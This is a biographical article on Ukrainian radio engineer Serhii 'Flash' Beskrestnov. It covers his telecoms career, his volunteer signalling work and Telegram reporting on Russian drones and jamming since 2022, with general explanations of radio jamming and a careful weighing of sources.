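# Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov: radio engineer, Telegram blogger and defence adviser

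## Radio training and a telecoms career before 2022

Serhii Beskrestnov, known to most Ukrainians as "Flash", is a radio engineer who specialises in military communications, drones and electronic warfare (detecting, disrupting or deceiving an opponent's radio signals and protecting one's own). Since 17 July 2026 he has advised President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on defence technology. Komersant Ukrainian's *After meeting with Zelenskyy, "Flash" was appointed to a new position* (2026) reported from the decree that he is a non-staff adviser, with a title from the president but no salaried post in the president's office. For nearly six months before this appointment, he advised Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister. Both appointments resulted from his work after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. When the invasion began, he was in his late forties and had worked with radio for about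 25 years, nearly all of them in civilian business.

### Childhood, college and a radio factory

The fullest account of Beskrestnov's early life is Charlie Metcalfe's profile in MIT Technology Review, *Meet the radio-obsessed civilian shaping Ukraine's drone defense* (September 2024). He grew up in Kyiv, tinkered with discarded military radios, joined an after-school radio club and talked over the air to amateurs in other countries. Amateur radio operators tune and often build their own stations, then try to contact strangers as far away as possible on frequencies that governments set aside for them. Those who keep at it learn how an antenna's length affects a signal and how to pick out a faint voice from noise.

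These childhood details rest on Beskrestnov's own recollection. DroneXL (2024), a drone news site, repeated them the same month, but it was summarising Metcalfe and so does not corroborate them. A separate source, the Reuters story *Chernobyl comes back to life in Ukrainian computer game* (Chornokondratenko, 2019), gives his birthplace as Kyiv and his age as 12 on 26 April 1986, the day of the Chernobyl accident, which puts his birth in 1973 or 1974. It also reports that the accident forced his family to evacuate, but not where they were living.

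In 1997 he graduated from a military communications college. A short biography in Komersant Ukrainian's *Russians attempted to kill Sergei "Flash" Beskrestnov*, from April 2026, identifies it as the Kyiv Military Institute of Management and Communications and his subject as radio and space communications. It gives the same graduation year as Metcalfe. However, the biography cites no source, and it wrongly dates the start of his work for the defence minister to January 2025. ArmyInform's *Serhii (Flash) Beskrestnov Appointed Advisor to the Minister of Defense* (2026) dates the announcement to 25 January 2026, so the biography's other dates deserve some caution.

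After college he spent about a year in a military radio factory, by his own account, and then left for the mobile phone industry.

### Mobile networks and the name "Flash"

Beskrestnov told Metcalfe that his nickname came from a commercial mobile-network project called "Flash", which he had worked on years before he had anything to do with a front line. News reports often describe "Flash" as his call sign, the name a soldier uses on the radio, and it now serves as one. The story of its origin seems to have no independent source.

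He rose to head of department at the company that later became Vodafone Ukraine, one of the country's largest mobile operators. Komersant Ukrainian says he held "top management positions" at the forerunners of both Vodafone and Kyivstar. A department head at a large operator is senior but doesn't usually help run the company, so the more modest title is safer to repeat. The two accounts also differ on how long he stayed. Metcalfe's profile says a decade and a half, which would take him into the early 2010s, while Komersant Ukrainian says he concentrated on his own IT projects from 2009. His job and his own business may have overlapped for a few years, but no published employment record confirms this.

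According to the same biography, he also studied at European training centres, covering GSM (the digital standard that most of the world's mobile networks used in the 1990s and 2000s) and radio relay, which carries traffic from mast to mast by narrow radio beam. This is probably the part of his civilian career most relevant to his later work. Radio engineers at a mobile operator decide where the masts go and which frequencies each one uses, and they trace the cause of dropped calls, which is quite often another transmitter.

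His own businesses were related to communications. When he became an adviser to the defence ministry in January 2026, Ukrinform's *Fedorov appoints tech blogger Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov as advisor* still described him as involved in a private communications business. Only one of his ventures, a game, drew much outside attention before the war.

### Isotopium: Chernobyl

Isotopium: Chernobyl was an online game in which players drove small, real robot tanks through a scale model of the abandoned town of Prypyat, collecting an invented energy source and knocking out rivals. Beskrestnov and his partner Alexey Fateyev built the model in the basement of an apartment block in Brovary, outside Kyiv, working from Google maps and hundreds of photographs. Players steered the tanks from home, watching live video from a camera on top of each one. Reuters' *Chernobyl comes alive in Ukrainian computer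 game* (2019) put the cost of a tank at $500. Beskrestnov, whose first name the agency spelled "Sergey", told Reuters that many players at first took the town for computer graphics and wrote in to praise the textures.

The game took two years to make, according to TheGamer, and opened in an early test version in autumn 2018. By 2 November, when Stately Play's *Drone Zone* (2018) was published, anyone could try a timed demo while the company, Remote Games, raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. By its own count, Remote Games had 62,615 registered players the following April, some 15,000 of them in France, though registration was free. An hour of play cost $9 and only 20 people could play at once, so a full arena brought in at most $180 an hour. The founders talked of a successor set on Mars, with 1,000 robots controlled at once.

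Outsiders tested the central technical claim, that a person far away could drive one of these machines without noticing a delay. Shaun Prescott, Australian editor of the magazine PC Gamer, found the controls clumsy. He quickly got his tank stuck in a shed, ran out of energy and was asked to pay. Yet in PC Gamer's *This browser game lets you control real-life robots in a scale model*, he reported no lag or stutter on a poor internet connection. There must have been some delay, because if he played from Australia, a signal in optical fibre would need about 0.15 seconds to reach Ukraine and return, but a lag that short is hard to notice when driving a slow tank. Stately Play made a similar point, that a bad connection causes less trouble when driving a wheeled vehicle than when flying.

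### Radio links, jamming and frequency hopping

The game depended on two streams of data, commands going out to the robot and video coming back. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is small and cheap and flown by a pilot watching the feed from its camera, depends on the same two streams. Both normally travel by radio. The pilot cannot steer if the commands stop arriving, and without video can still send commands but cannot tell what they will do. A lost connection in the game left a toy tank standing in a basement, but a drone in the air has no such safe state.

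A radio transmitter drives a rapidly alternating current into an antenna, which sends out a wave. The number of alternations per second is the frequency. To carry information, the transmitter makes small changes to the wave according to an agreed code, and a receiver tuned to the same frequency picks up the wave and decodes the changes. The wave spreads out as it travels, so the received signal is very weak. In open air, its power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. Obstacles weaken the signal further, so radio-relay engineers place their masts in sight of each other. Drone pilots face the same limit. Robert Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, a defence think tank in London, notes that line-of-sight radio control loses its signal at longer distances and behind barriers.

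Whether the link works depends on how much stronger the wanted signal is than everything else on the same frequency. Mobile operators routinely deal with this problem because they have too few frequencies to give each mast its own. They reuse each frequency, keeping the masts that share it far enough apart that a phone receives one much more strongly than the others. In a badly planned network, these masts interfere with each other.

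Jamming does the same thing on purpose. The jammer sends a stronger signal on the frequency a receiver is using, and the receiver loses the signal it needs. Suppose a drone is 4 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer, and both transmit on the same frequency with equal power. For the simple case of open air and similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to wanted signal at the drone is

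J/S = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

With equal power, that gives 1 × 4², or 16. The jammer's signal arrives 16 times stronger than the operator's because the jammer is nearer. If the jammer also has ten times the operator's power, the ratio rises to 160. The operator's signal still reaches the drone's antenna as strongly as before, but the receiver can no longer decode the commands in it.

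A jammer's effect depends on its distance from the receiver. The drone receives the commands, while the pilot's equipment, perhaps several kilometres back, receives the video. A jammer near the drone may therefore cut off the commands but leave the video intact.

One defence against jamming is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch rapidly between frequencies in a shared order, so that a jammer on any one frequency disrupts little of the signal. The method is older than drones, and GSM includes a version of it. A phone and its mast can change channel about 217 times a second, which spreads the interference so thinly that the caller may not hear it. An engineer who studied GSM would have learned about hopping as a routine tool of network planning.

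Hopping means a jammer needs more power or a closer position, but a powerful or close enough jammer can still break the link. If the link in the example hops over 50 channels, a jammer that stays on one of them spoils one transmission in 50, and the link can resend what was lost. If the jammer instead spreads its power evenly over all 50, each channel gets a fiftieth of it and the ratio drops from 160 to 3.2, which may still be enough to break a simple link. If the jammer then moves back to 2 kilometres from the drone, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the operator's signal is slightly stronger than the jammer's.

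Engineers also change drone frequencies more slowly, between one batch and the next. "Frequencies keep changing because electronic warfare systems have learned to jam the old ones," Beskrestnov said in May 2026, in UNITED24 Media's *Five Shaheds Had One Mission*. Designers move their drones to frequencies that existing jammers do not cover, and jammer makers then adapt to cover them. He said in the same interview that some new solutions last a week and others much longer.

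His example of a long-lived one was the fibre-optic drone, which replaces the radio link with a cable that unwinds behind it and carries commands and video. A Ukrainian manufacturer demonstrated one for NPR's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025), leaving hundreds of yards of fibre in trees and bushes. The manufacturer said that Ukraine made its breakthrough in 2023 and that Russia soon caught up. Radio jamming doesn't work on these drones, though Tollast points out that the fibre can tangle or snap. In May 2026, Beskrestnov thought there was still no effective countermeasure.

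### Officer or civilian

Descriptions of his military status contradict one another, sometimes in reports of the same event. When Fedorov appointed him in January 2026, Censor.NET's *Serhii Beskrestnov (Flash) became advisor to Ministry of Defence* called him a "military officer", and dev.ua's *Military signalman Flash has joined the team of advisors* called him a signalman. Ukrinform described him as a tech blogger who had taught soldiers as a volunteer. All three reports were based on the same announcement by the minister. The Ministry of Defence's own version, *Mykhailo Fedorov appoints Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov as adviser on defense technology*, credits him with work at the front and with training service members but gives him no rank, so the newsrooms appear to have added the military labels.

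Earlier evidence also suggests that he was a civilian, although Komersant Ukrainian reports that he appeared wearing a lieutenant's insignia in the summer of 2023. The same outlet reports that in early 2024 he told the press he was not a career officer in the armed forces and held no official position. In September 2024 Metcalfe's headline called him a civilian, and DroneXL wrote that he was not a soldier.

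The insignia are compatible with his denial. Ukrainian military institutes ordinarily commission their graduates as lieutenants, and a graduate who goes into civilian work can keep the rank in the reserve. That would explain what he wore in 2023 and why some outlets call him a "former officer", but it is an inference, since Komersant Ukrainian does not explain the insignia. Someone who is "not a career officer" could still have served in wartime as a reservist. But he also said he held no official position, which makes such service unlikely for early 2024, though the summer of 2023 is less certain. The denial is his own word, but he had little to gain by disowning a rank when his audience was largely soldiers.

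The dated evidence from early 2024 onward fits the description "civilian with a military education". "Signalman" is a fair name for his trade, but nothing in the ministry's announcement indicates that he was a "military officer" in January 2026.

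## Volunteer work with Ukrainian units from February 2022

In early 2022, while still working on Isotopium, Beskrestnov prepared for an invasion by organising a radio network for Kyiv's northern suburbs, which lie between the capital and the Belarusian border. It was the first of three volunteer projects that made him known among soldiers. The other two were an online help desk for military signallers and regular trips to the front in a van full of receivers. Most details of these projects come from Charlie Metcalfe's profile in MIT Technology Review, which draws on Beskrestnov's own account and interviews with soldiers and volunteers.

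### The radio network north of Kyiv

The network centred on a repeater, a station that receives radio transmissions and rebroadcasts them over a wider area. Beskrestnov set it up about 65 metres above the ground, and according to Metcalfe, it covered about 200 square kilometres. Another radio amateur programmed handheld radios and distributed them to residents and volunteers.

The antenna's height mattered most. Two people with handheld radios among houses and trees may lose contact after a kilometre or two. Over smooth ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres, which gives about 33 kilometres for an antenna at 65 metres. The coverage figure of 200 square kilometres corresponds to a circle with a radius of only 8 kilometres. This is well within the horizon and about what one would expect when weak handsets have to reach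 the repeater through walls and woodland. Two users at opposite edges of that circle, 16 kilometres apart, could talk to each other through the repeater.

Russian forces invaded on 24 February and knocked out both the mobile and the fibre-optic networks in the area, as Beskrestnov had expected. Even between two people in the same street, a mobile call travels from the nearest mast over fibre or radio relay to a switching centre, which may be in another part of the city, and back out to the second phone. If the fibre is cut, or the mast's backup batteries run down after a power failure, a charged phone cannot make calls. The radio network consisted of the repeater, which needed only electricity and an intact antenna, and the users' handsets. If the repeater had failed, people close to each other could still have talked directly from handset to handset.

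This simplicity made the network vulnerable. A single shell could have knocked out the repeater, and a jammer could have blocked its signal. Unless the radios were encrypted, any Russian signaller who found the frequency could have listened in. These were probably acceptable risks for a network that had to be assembled in a few weeks from equipment civilians could get.

Residents and volunteers used the radios to tell one another where Russian troops were moving. Soldiers had no reason to be on the same frequency, so Beskrestnov passed the reports on to several professional army units, including a special reconnaissance unit. A report was useful for perhaps an hour, until the troops had moved on, so sending it quickly mattered as much as the radios' range. It is much harder to establish how far the reports affected the fighting.

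Two Ukrainian biographies give slightly different accounts. Komersant Ukrainian credits Beskrestnov with organising a military communications network in the north of the region with the 3rd Special Operations Regiment and the 136th Territorial Defence Battalion. Petro Zakharchuk (Захарчук, 2026), in *Сергій Флеш* ("Serhii Flash"), a biography on a Kyiv local news site, names the same two units but says Beskrestnov helped to set up military radio communications there. Neither mentions a civilian network built before the invasion. He may have done both jobs, or the biographies may be describing the same repeater from the army's point of view. The reconnaissance unit that Metcalfe mentions without naming could well be part of the 3rd Regiment.

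The biographies by Komersant Ukrainian and Zakharchuk are so alike that they may share a source, and both are too careless with dates to settle the point. Zakharchuk, for example, credits Beskrestnov with almost half a century of life with radio, but says he was born in December 1974 and started using a soldering iron at 14, which makes about 37 years.

Local officials provide better support. The head of the district's military administration gave Beskrestnov an award for his part in the defence of Kyiv, and the head of the district council praised him to Metcalfe. Both were in a position to know whether the radios had worked, so it is fairly safe to accept that the network existed and that people relied on it. Its exact coverage and which units it served are less certain.

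### Military Signalmen

About a month into the invasion, Beskrestnov opened a private group called "Military Signalmen" on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He invited civilian radio experts he knew and put them in the same chat as the army's communications specialists. He remembers telling members that they could ask him anything and he would try to find the answer.

Members' early questions were basic, such as how to update a radio's software, reset a forgotten password or set up the internal communications of a large vehicle. These are small problems for an engineer, but a unit cannot use a radio if nobody knows its password. The army had drafted many people with little relevant experience as signallers. Beskrestnov thought that the professionals were badly trained too, and dismissed large parts of the military's communications courses as "either nonsense or junk". The Korolov Zhytomyr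 Military Institute, where many of the specialists train, declined to comment to Metcalfe, so only his side is on record. The questions give his view some support, since a well-trained signaller should not need a stranger's help with a password.

At first Beskrestnov and his civilian colleagues answered most of the questions. As the group grew, signallers who had solved a problem began to answer others who had just run into it. A civilian telecoms engineer may know far more about antennas than a brigade's signaller, but will not know how a particular army radio behaves after a winter in a dugout, while another signaller may. Everyone in the chat could read each reply, so one good answer could save many people from asking the same question.

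By 2024 the service had almost 2,000 military communications specialists. Signal limits a group to 1,000 members, so the service presumably used more than one chat by then. Zakharchuk writes of technical support for "several thousand" signallers from April 2022 onward, without saying when it reached that size. His figure may include later growth or people Beskrestnov helped by other means. The lower figure is better to use because it is dated.

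The number of requests was another reason for the shift from one expert to many. Beskrestnov told Metcalfe that he received 500 messages a day asking for help. At two minutes each, replies would have taken him more than 16 hours a day, so either many messages went unanswered or other people dealt with them. Even if he overstated the number by half, he could not have run the service alone for long.

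Soldiers who used his advice spoke of him warmly. A special forces officer called him a celebrity, and an army aviation specialist compared him to a ray of sun. A soldier with the call sign "Igrok", who worked with drones in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, was more informative. He knew nothing of Beskrestnov's background, but said that most engineers and all pilots were ignorant about radios and antennas, and rated Beskrestnov's work among the strongest forces keeping Ukraine's aerial defence in good condition. Igrok had no evident stake in Beskrestnov's reputation, and he gave a reason for his praise, which was that Beskrestnov supplied knowledge drone crews lacked. Still, this is one man's judgement of a very large system. Nobody has published a comparison of units that used the group with units that did not, and making one in wartime would be difficult.

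### Who was in the group

The main objection to Military Signalmen arose from the same openness. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but the app decrypts every message for every member, including any hostile reader who has joined the group. The group's security therefore depended on whom it let in.

Beskrestnov says that he and his colleagues vetted members, but some soldiers told Metcalfe that they had joined without any vetting. Their accounts deserve more weight than his general assurance, because they were describing their own experience and, as users of the service, had no obvious reason to discredit it. Both claims may be true if vetting varied over time or depended on who was adding members. Beskrestnov concedes that Russians may have got in.

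An infiltrator could have learned from a question about a password that a unit had a certain model of radio and nobody who knew how to use it. A question about interference would have been more useful, because it would have shown that Russian jamming was working, and perhaps where. A Russian engineer could also have read the answers and started on a countermeasure. But much of the early traffic concerned settings that any owner's manual explains, and those answers would have given a Russian reader very little.

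An informal chat with weak checks would have been hard to defend if the army had offered its signallers quick, competent help through a closed official channel. Beskrestnov argues that no such help existed, and the group's growth suggests that thousands of small problems were going unsolved elsewhere. But this need doesn't excuse poor vetting once the group had grown large. By 2024 it was close to being part of the army's technical support, and an army would normally check the identity of everyone on such a channel. Stricter checks would have made the group slower to join and probably smaller. Beskrestnov evidently preferred a larger group, or at least did not stop one from forming.

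### The van

Beskrestnov drove to the front about once a month, for several days at a time, to find problems that soldiers had not recognised or had no time to describe in the chat group. He told Metcalfe that the risks frightened him, but said, "From Kyiv, nobody sees the real situation."

He had turned a black Volkswagen van into a listening station to search for Russian radio transmissions. Slashdot's *The Radio-Obsessed Civilian Shaping Ukraine's Drone Defense*, a digest of Metcalfe's article, reproduces its description of the van, with stacks of radio hardware in the back, an array of antennas on the roof and two small devices on the dashboard to warn of nearby drones. The usual tool for finding transmissions is a spectrum analyser, which shows which frequencies are in use and how strong the signals are. With practice, an operator learns to recognise a type of drone from the shape of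 its signal on the screen.

Beskrestnov could not have done any of this from home, because the horizon limits radio range, which is also why the Kyiv repeater had to be high up. By the rule of thumb above, a reconnaissance drone flying at 1,000 metres has a radio horizon of about 130 kilometres. An FPV drone at 100 metres has a horizon of about 40 kilometres, and its transmitter may be too weak to reach that far. The eastern front is hundreds of kilometres from Kyiv, so an engineer in the capital could study a captured drone but could not hear which frequencies its operators were using that week or how many drones were in the air at once. Early in 2024 Beskrestnov reported recording five different Russian reconnaissance drones in one night, one of them directly above the van.

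He also went to find out what problems the troops were having, some of which have little to do with the enemy. A jammer that works in a test may fail in a trench because its battery is flat by noon or its antenna is behind a bank of earth. Ukrainian jammers can also break the links of Ukrainian drones flying nearby. The soldiers may see only that a drone has crashed, but someone with a receiver might be able to work out why.

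Listening was safer than transmitting because a receiver emits almost nothing that an opponent could trace. But a drone operator could still see that the van was covered in antennas, which made it an attractive target.

The evidence for these trips is reasonably good. Metcalfe inspected the van and its contents in May 2024, but beside a reservoir near Kyiv. The monthly schedule is Beskrestnov's own account. Official confirmation of the front-line work came in January 2026, when Fedorov, the minister, announced Beskrestnov's appointment and, according to ArmyInform, said he had worked directly at the front since the full-scale invasion began. Fedorov had reason to praise a man he had just chosen, and he gave no places or dates. But he was speaking for the ministry, and many soldiers could have contradicted him if the claim were false.

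### Training, guides and the Center for Radio Technologies

Fedorov added in the same statement that Beskrestnov had trained military personnel in the "hottest spots". According to Zakharchuk, he trained army and National Guard units from April 2022. Komersant Ukrainian lists his subjects as countering drones, analysing their signals and using electronic warfare equipment in practice. There is no record of how many soldiers he taught or whether they did better afterwards. In a Facebook post in February 2024, he encouraged soldiers to learn to recognise drone signals and judge how far away a drone was, which would let a unit take cover without waiting for an expert.

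He also wrote guides to making anti-drone equipment on a small budget. Cheap equipment suited the conditions because a unit might lose a device to shelling within days, and a change of Russian frequencies could make an expensive one obsolete almost as fast. A soldier with a guide and some skill could also have something working before a request for official equipment had gone through. Homemade equipment is uneven in quality, however, without the testing a factory can do on every unit it ships. A jammer may transmit at much lower power than its maker believes, or on the wrong frequency, and its crew may not find out until a drone arrives.

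According to both Ukrainian biographies, Beskrestnov has headed a non-governmental organisation called the Center for Radio Technologies since 2024. Komersant Ukrainian does not describe the centre's staff, funding or projects, so it is unclear whether the centre took over his informal work or simply gave him a legal body through which to do it. A legal body could be useful to a volunteer who handles donated equipment and deals with manufacturers.

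By September 2024 he had also received two medals of commendation, one from the commander of Ukraine's ground forces and the other from the Ministry of Defence. The medals are stronger evidence that his work was valued than compliments from individual soldiers, because two institutions chose to recognise an outsider's work, but they do not amount to approval of everything he did. The armed forces declined Metcalfe's repeated requests for comment, and Beskrestnov said some senior officers refused to deal with him at all, largely because of what he was publishing.

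## The Telegram channel as a source on electronic warfare

Most of what these officers objected to appeared on the messaging app Telegram, where Beskrestnov runs a public channel called "Serhii FLASH | About technology". He posts there about Russian drones, jammers and radios, and shares much of the same material on Facebook. Ukrainian newsrooms repeat his posts, often on the same day, and foreign analysts cite them. Few of these readers can check what he writes, so how he gets his information matters.

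### How he gathers material

Some of the channel's information comes from his own monitoring, mainly on trips in his van. A recording of a drone's signal is good evidence that a transmitter was active on that frequency in that place that night, but weak evidence about the rest of a front more than a thousand kilometres long. Soldiers also send him messages every day, which cover far more of the front, but he usually cannot inspect what they describe.

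He also examines captured and crashed equipment. On 27 November 2026 he reported that Russian troops had begun actively using Ascent, a Chinese digital communications system. According to Bigmir's *"Флеш" розповів про нову систему зв'язку росіян* (2026) ("'Flash' describes the Russians' new communications system"), he identified its chipset as the Artosyn AR8030 and said that it used a closed protocol and AES-256 encryption. Anyone who opens a captured set can check the chipset, but confirming that the system is in active use is harder because it requires sightings from many places. The encryption stops Ukrainian signallers from understanding the traffic, although they can still detect and locate the transmissions.

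A part can also suggest a use that nobody has yet observed. In October 2026 Beskrestnov showed modems that could form a mesh network, in which each device passes on its neighbours' traffic. A string of Shaheds (Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia now builds itself) carrying such modems could relay an operator's commands deep into Ukraine. NV's *Flash shows Mesh modems that could be used to build repeaters* (2026) was right to use "could" in its headline, since he was demonstrating what the hardware might look like. However, the title in the browser tab says Shaheds already use such repeaters.

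Other newsrooms have been less careful. OBOZ.UA's profile page *Сергій Бескрестнов Флеш* ("Serhii Beskrestnov Flash") credits him with being the first to report both jet-powered Shaheds and Russian FPV drones with machine vision. It gives no dates or links for either claim and calls him a serviceman. It also describes him as one of the strongest practical experts in drones, electronic warfare and the analysis of enemy decisions, in nearly the same words as UNITED24 Media's May 2026 interview. One newsroom probably copied the other, or both used the same blurb, so the two descriptions are not independent assessments.

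### The audience

Metcalfe's profile of September 2024 reported that Beskrestnov had more than 127,000 followers across several platforms. In January 2026 Business Insider's *Ukraine's new 35-year-old defense minister building a 'team of new leaders'* reported about 156,000 for the Telegram channel alone. The earlier figure may count twice anyone who followed him on both Telegram and Facebook. Even if all 127,000 had been on Telegram, the channel would have grown by more than a fifth in 16 months, and the true growth was probably larger.

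Beskrestnov has written thousands of posts on the channel. Telegram numbers a channel's messages consecutively, and the post that 24 Kanal's *Полет в тишине* (2026) ("Flight in silence") linked to on 12 November 2026 was number 7,857. The actual number of posts is lower because deleted messages and separate photos in an album also use up numbers. Four of his reports, from January 2024 to November 2026, give an idea of how reliable the material is and what happens to it once others repeat it.

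### Jammers on tanks, January 2024

In January 2024 Beskrestnov published advice for tank crews whose jammers were disrupting their own radios. The post had 48,000 views, according to Metcalfe.

Crews fit jammers to tanks to cut the command link of approaching FPV drones. The tank's radio antenna is only a couple of metres from the jammer, while the commander may be 2 kilometres away. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a source a thousand times closer arrives a million times stronger if both transmit with equal power on the same frequency. Even if only a ten-thousandth of the jammer's power spilled into the voice channel, it would still be a hundred times stronger than the commander's signal. The crew would then have to choose between hearing orders and being protected from drones. Ordinary engineering remedies include keeping the jammer off the crew's frequencies, fitting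 filters and moving the antennas apart.

Of the four reports, this one requires the least trust in its author, because a crew can test it in a minute by switching the jammer off and on. A manufacturer may miss this kind of fault if it tests the jammer without a working radio beside it. It is unknown how much the advice helped, because the view count does not show whether anyone moved an antenna. Most of the 48,000 views must have come from people outside tank crews, since probably only a few thousand people in Ukraine served in tanks.

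### Fibre-optic drones, March 2024

Beskrestnov reported an early sighting of a Russian fibre-optic drone in March 2024. Ukraine already had fibre-optic drones, but Russian ones were new.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that publishes daily assessments of the fighting, found in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) that these drones had posed new problems for Ukrainian forces from mid-2024. Beskrestnov's report therefore came a few months before they had much effect, about as early as a warning based on an actual drone could come.

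He followed it in March 2025 with a warning about the Serebryanske Forest in eastern Ukraine. Trees weaken radio signals, so FPV drones had rarely been able to reach targets deep in the forest, and Ukrainian drivers considered its roads fairly safe. Trees don't block a signal sent through a cable. Beskrestnov said that Russian crews were now hitting trucks on those roads and that the attacks had surprised Ukrainian troops. The cable sometimes snags on branches, but ISW judged that enough drones got through to affect Ukrainian operations. ISW also cited a Ukrainian serviceman who in July 2025 described a large contested zone in the same forest. His account supports the warning, though it came four months later and does not confirm every detail.

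ISW put the drones' range at about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 kilometres that summer. The longer-range versions carry a small warhead of 1.5 to 3 kilograms, which Beskrestnov said was enough to stop a car and injure the people in it.

In May 2026, more than two years after the first sighting, he said that there was still no effective countermeasure. This is plainly right for jamming, but too strong if a countermeasure includes anything that reduces losses. By July 2025 Ukrainian authorities were hanging nets over major roads in Donetsk region, and soldiers can shoot a drone down however it is guided. Nobody had found a cheap device that a unit could switch on, as it could against ordinary FPV drones, which is probably what he meant.

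Fibre-optic drones also limit his own monitoring. They send nothing by radio, so neither a spectrum analyser nor the receivers in his van can detect them. To learn about them, he has to depend on wreckage and on what soldiers tell him.

### A casualty figure from near Pokrovsk, 2025

In the same report, from August 2025, ISW argued that Russian drones were severely restricting movement on the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in the east. Part of its evidence came from Beskrestnov, who had cited an unnamed medical facility in the Pokrovsk area in reporting that 70 percent of injuries to soldiers and civilians came from FPV drone attacks along roads.

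He had a plausible reason to leave out the facility's name, since Russia has struck hospitals, but without it nobody else can check the figure. ISW attributed the figure to him and noted that he did not specify the facility. ISW gave neither the number of patients nor the period covered, so 70 percent could mean 14 people out of 20 or 700 out of 1,000.

A larger problem is that a hospital counts only the wounded who reach it. Suppose drones wound 50 people on the roads and another 50 are wounded in forward positions. Ambulances can get to most of those on the roads, so 45 arrive at the hospital. Evacuation from the trenches is much harder, and only 20 arrive from there. The hospital then records 45 road injuries out of 65, or 69 percent, although the true share was half. These numbers are invented, but ISW itself described drones hindering evacuations from the front, which would inflate the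 recorded share of road injuries. The share would be higher still at a hospital close to a heavily attacked road.

The figure is fair evidence that drones on the roads were causing a great many injuries near Pokrovsk that summer. It is weak evidence about Ukrainian casualties in general, though a hurried reader could easily misread ISW's wording, "injuries sustained by Ukrainian forces and civilians", as referring to them. ISW's argument did not depend on the figure, since soldiers in the area had also described two or three vehicles hit each day on one highway and supplies carried forward on foot.

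### Silent Shaheds, November 2026

By autumn 2026 a rumour was circulating in military groups on Signal that Russia had fitted jet-powered Shaheds with an additional electric motor to fly the last stretch silently. On 12 November Beskrestnov wrote, "There is no such motor," as quoted in Focus magazine's *"Шахед" может появиться из ниоткуда* (2026) ("A Shahed may appear from nowhere"). He said the drones switch off the jet engine shortly before the strike and coast. He added that some were flying extremely low where there were no obstacles, to avoid radar, and told mobile air-defence crews to allow for both.

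A rough calculation supports the physics. Jet-powered Shaheds fly at about 300 km/h, a speed that Beskrestnov gave in an interview for Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's new, young defence minister has won over many sceptics* (2026). Slowing from 300 to 200 km/h frees as much energy as a descent of about 200 metres. At an assumed but modest 7 metres forward for every metre of descent, that energy carries the drone 1.4 kilometres in about 20 seconds. Starting from a greater height would take it further. The drone can therefore glide without a second motor, which would add weight.

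This makes his account plausible but does not prove that Russian crews were doing it. Neither Focus nor 24 Kanal reported any recording or wreckage to support the post. His denial of the motor may well have been well founded, because he sees a lot of debris, and the solid copper and magnets of an electric motor should turn up in it. But he did not say how many wrecks he had examined.

24 Kanal published the story at 13:09, Focus followed half an hour later, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росіяни почали застосовувати реактивні "Шахеди" по-новому* (2026) ("Russians have started using jet-powered Shaheds in a new way") also carried it that day. Focus wrote that the Russians "may" be using the tactic, while 24 Kanal presented it as a fact. A day later, Vivdych's Euromaidan Press article *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (2026) reported ISW's view that the silent approach might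 get drones past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors, which listen for engines. ISW did not supply a second observation of the tactic, so all these reports relied on one witness.

The Financial Times handled his material more cautiously in a November 2025 article on Russian jet-powered glide bombs. The newspaper relied on the deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence for the bombs' new range of up to 200 kilometres, compared with 80 before. It used Beskrestnov's pictures of a bomb that came down in Poltava region, but called them "unconfirmed". Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,351* quotes the article at length.

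### The dispute over disclosure

Beskrestnov and his colleagues say that some senior officers consider him a security risk because he publishes too much and does too little to protect sensitive information. He told Metcalfe that these officers were insecure about their own contribution to the war. That may be true of some of them, but it does not answer their concern about security.

The charge is stronger against some posts than others. When he publishes the frequency of a Russian drone, the Russians learn only that Ukrainians have found it, and may change it sooner. But every Ukrainian unit that reads the post can adjust its jammers the same day, including units that an official bulletin would not reach for weeks. The benefit often outweighs the harm, since the frequencies rarely stay the same for long anyway.

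Posts about Ukrainian weaknesses are harder to defend. The advice on tank jammers revealed to any Russian reader that some crews could not jam and talk at the same time, which would help someone planning to attack them. He could have sent it through the closed Signal group, but that group had vetting problems and fewer tank crews would have seen it. The post on silent Shaheds was somewhere in between. It showed the Russians that Ukraine had noticed the tactic and had trouble with it, but the crews who most needed the warning were scattered across the country.

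A closed system would have avoided much of this. Beskrestnov told Metcalfe that he had proposed a database of frequencies for the military and that officials had refused. If so, the officers who complained about his openness had turned down a more discreet way of sharing the same knowledge. But the military may already have had such a database without his knowing, since it would have had good reason to restrict access and not to tell a civilian blogger. Even then, he would have been partly right, because signallers without access could not have used it.

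Metcalfe could not settle the matter. The armed forces stayed silent, so he heard the officers' criticism of Beskrestnov only from Beskrestnov and his friends. The profile is a much better source on Beskrestnov's standing at the front, where soldiers plainly valued his work. Metcalfe did not systematically check the posts for accuracy, and he could not measure what Russian readers had gained from them.

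Independent evidence of the hostility appeared in February 2026, after Beskrestnov had become an adviser to the defence minister. Ukrainska Pravda interviewed officers and drone operators and found unease about the new advisers among some of the military, including the General Staff. Some critics questioned Beskrestnov's expertise, and others complained that the advisers were civilians who had not joined up during the full-scale war. The newspaper did not name the critics or report a specific mistake by Beskrestnov. It defended his fellow adviser Serhii Sternenko, who raises money for drones, with testimony from units that had received thousands of them. It quoted no soldier on Beskrestnov's work, perhaps partly because advice is harder to count than drones.

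By then the complaint that he published too much had become less prominent, at least in public. Beskrestnov himself complained of being ignored, telling the newspaper that all the previous ministers had known what he wrote and "were all indifferent".

### From a line of jammers to autonomous drones

In 2024, Beskrestnov proposed setting up a line of cheap jammers along the front, but he said military officials had shown no interest. DroneXL also reported this in its summary of the profile.

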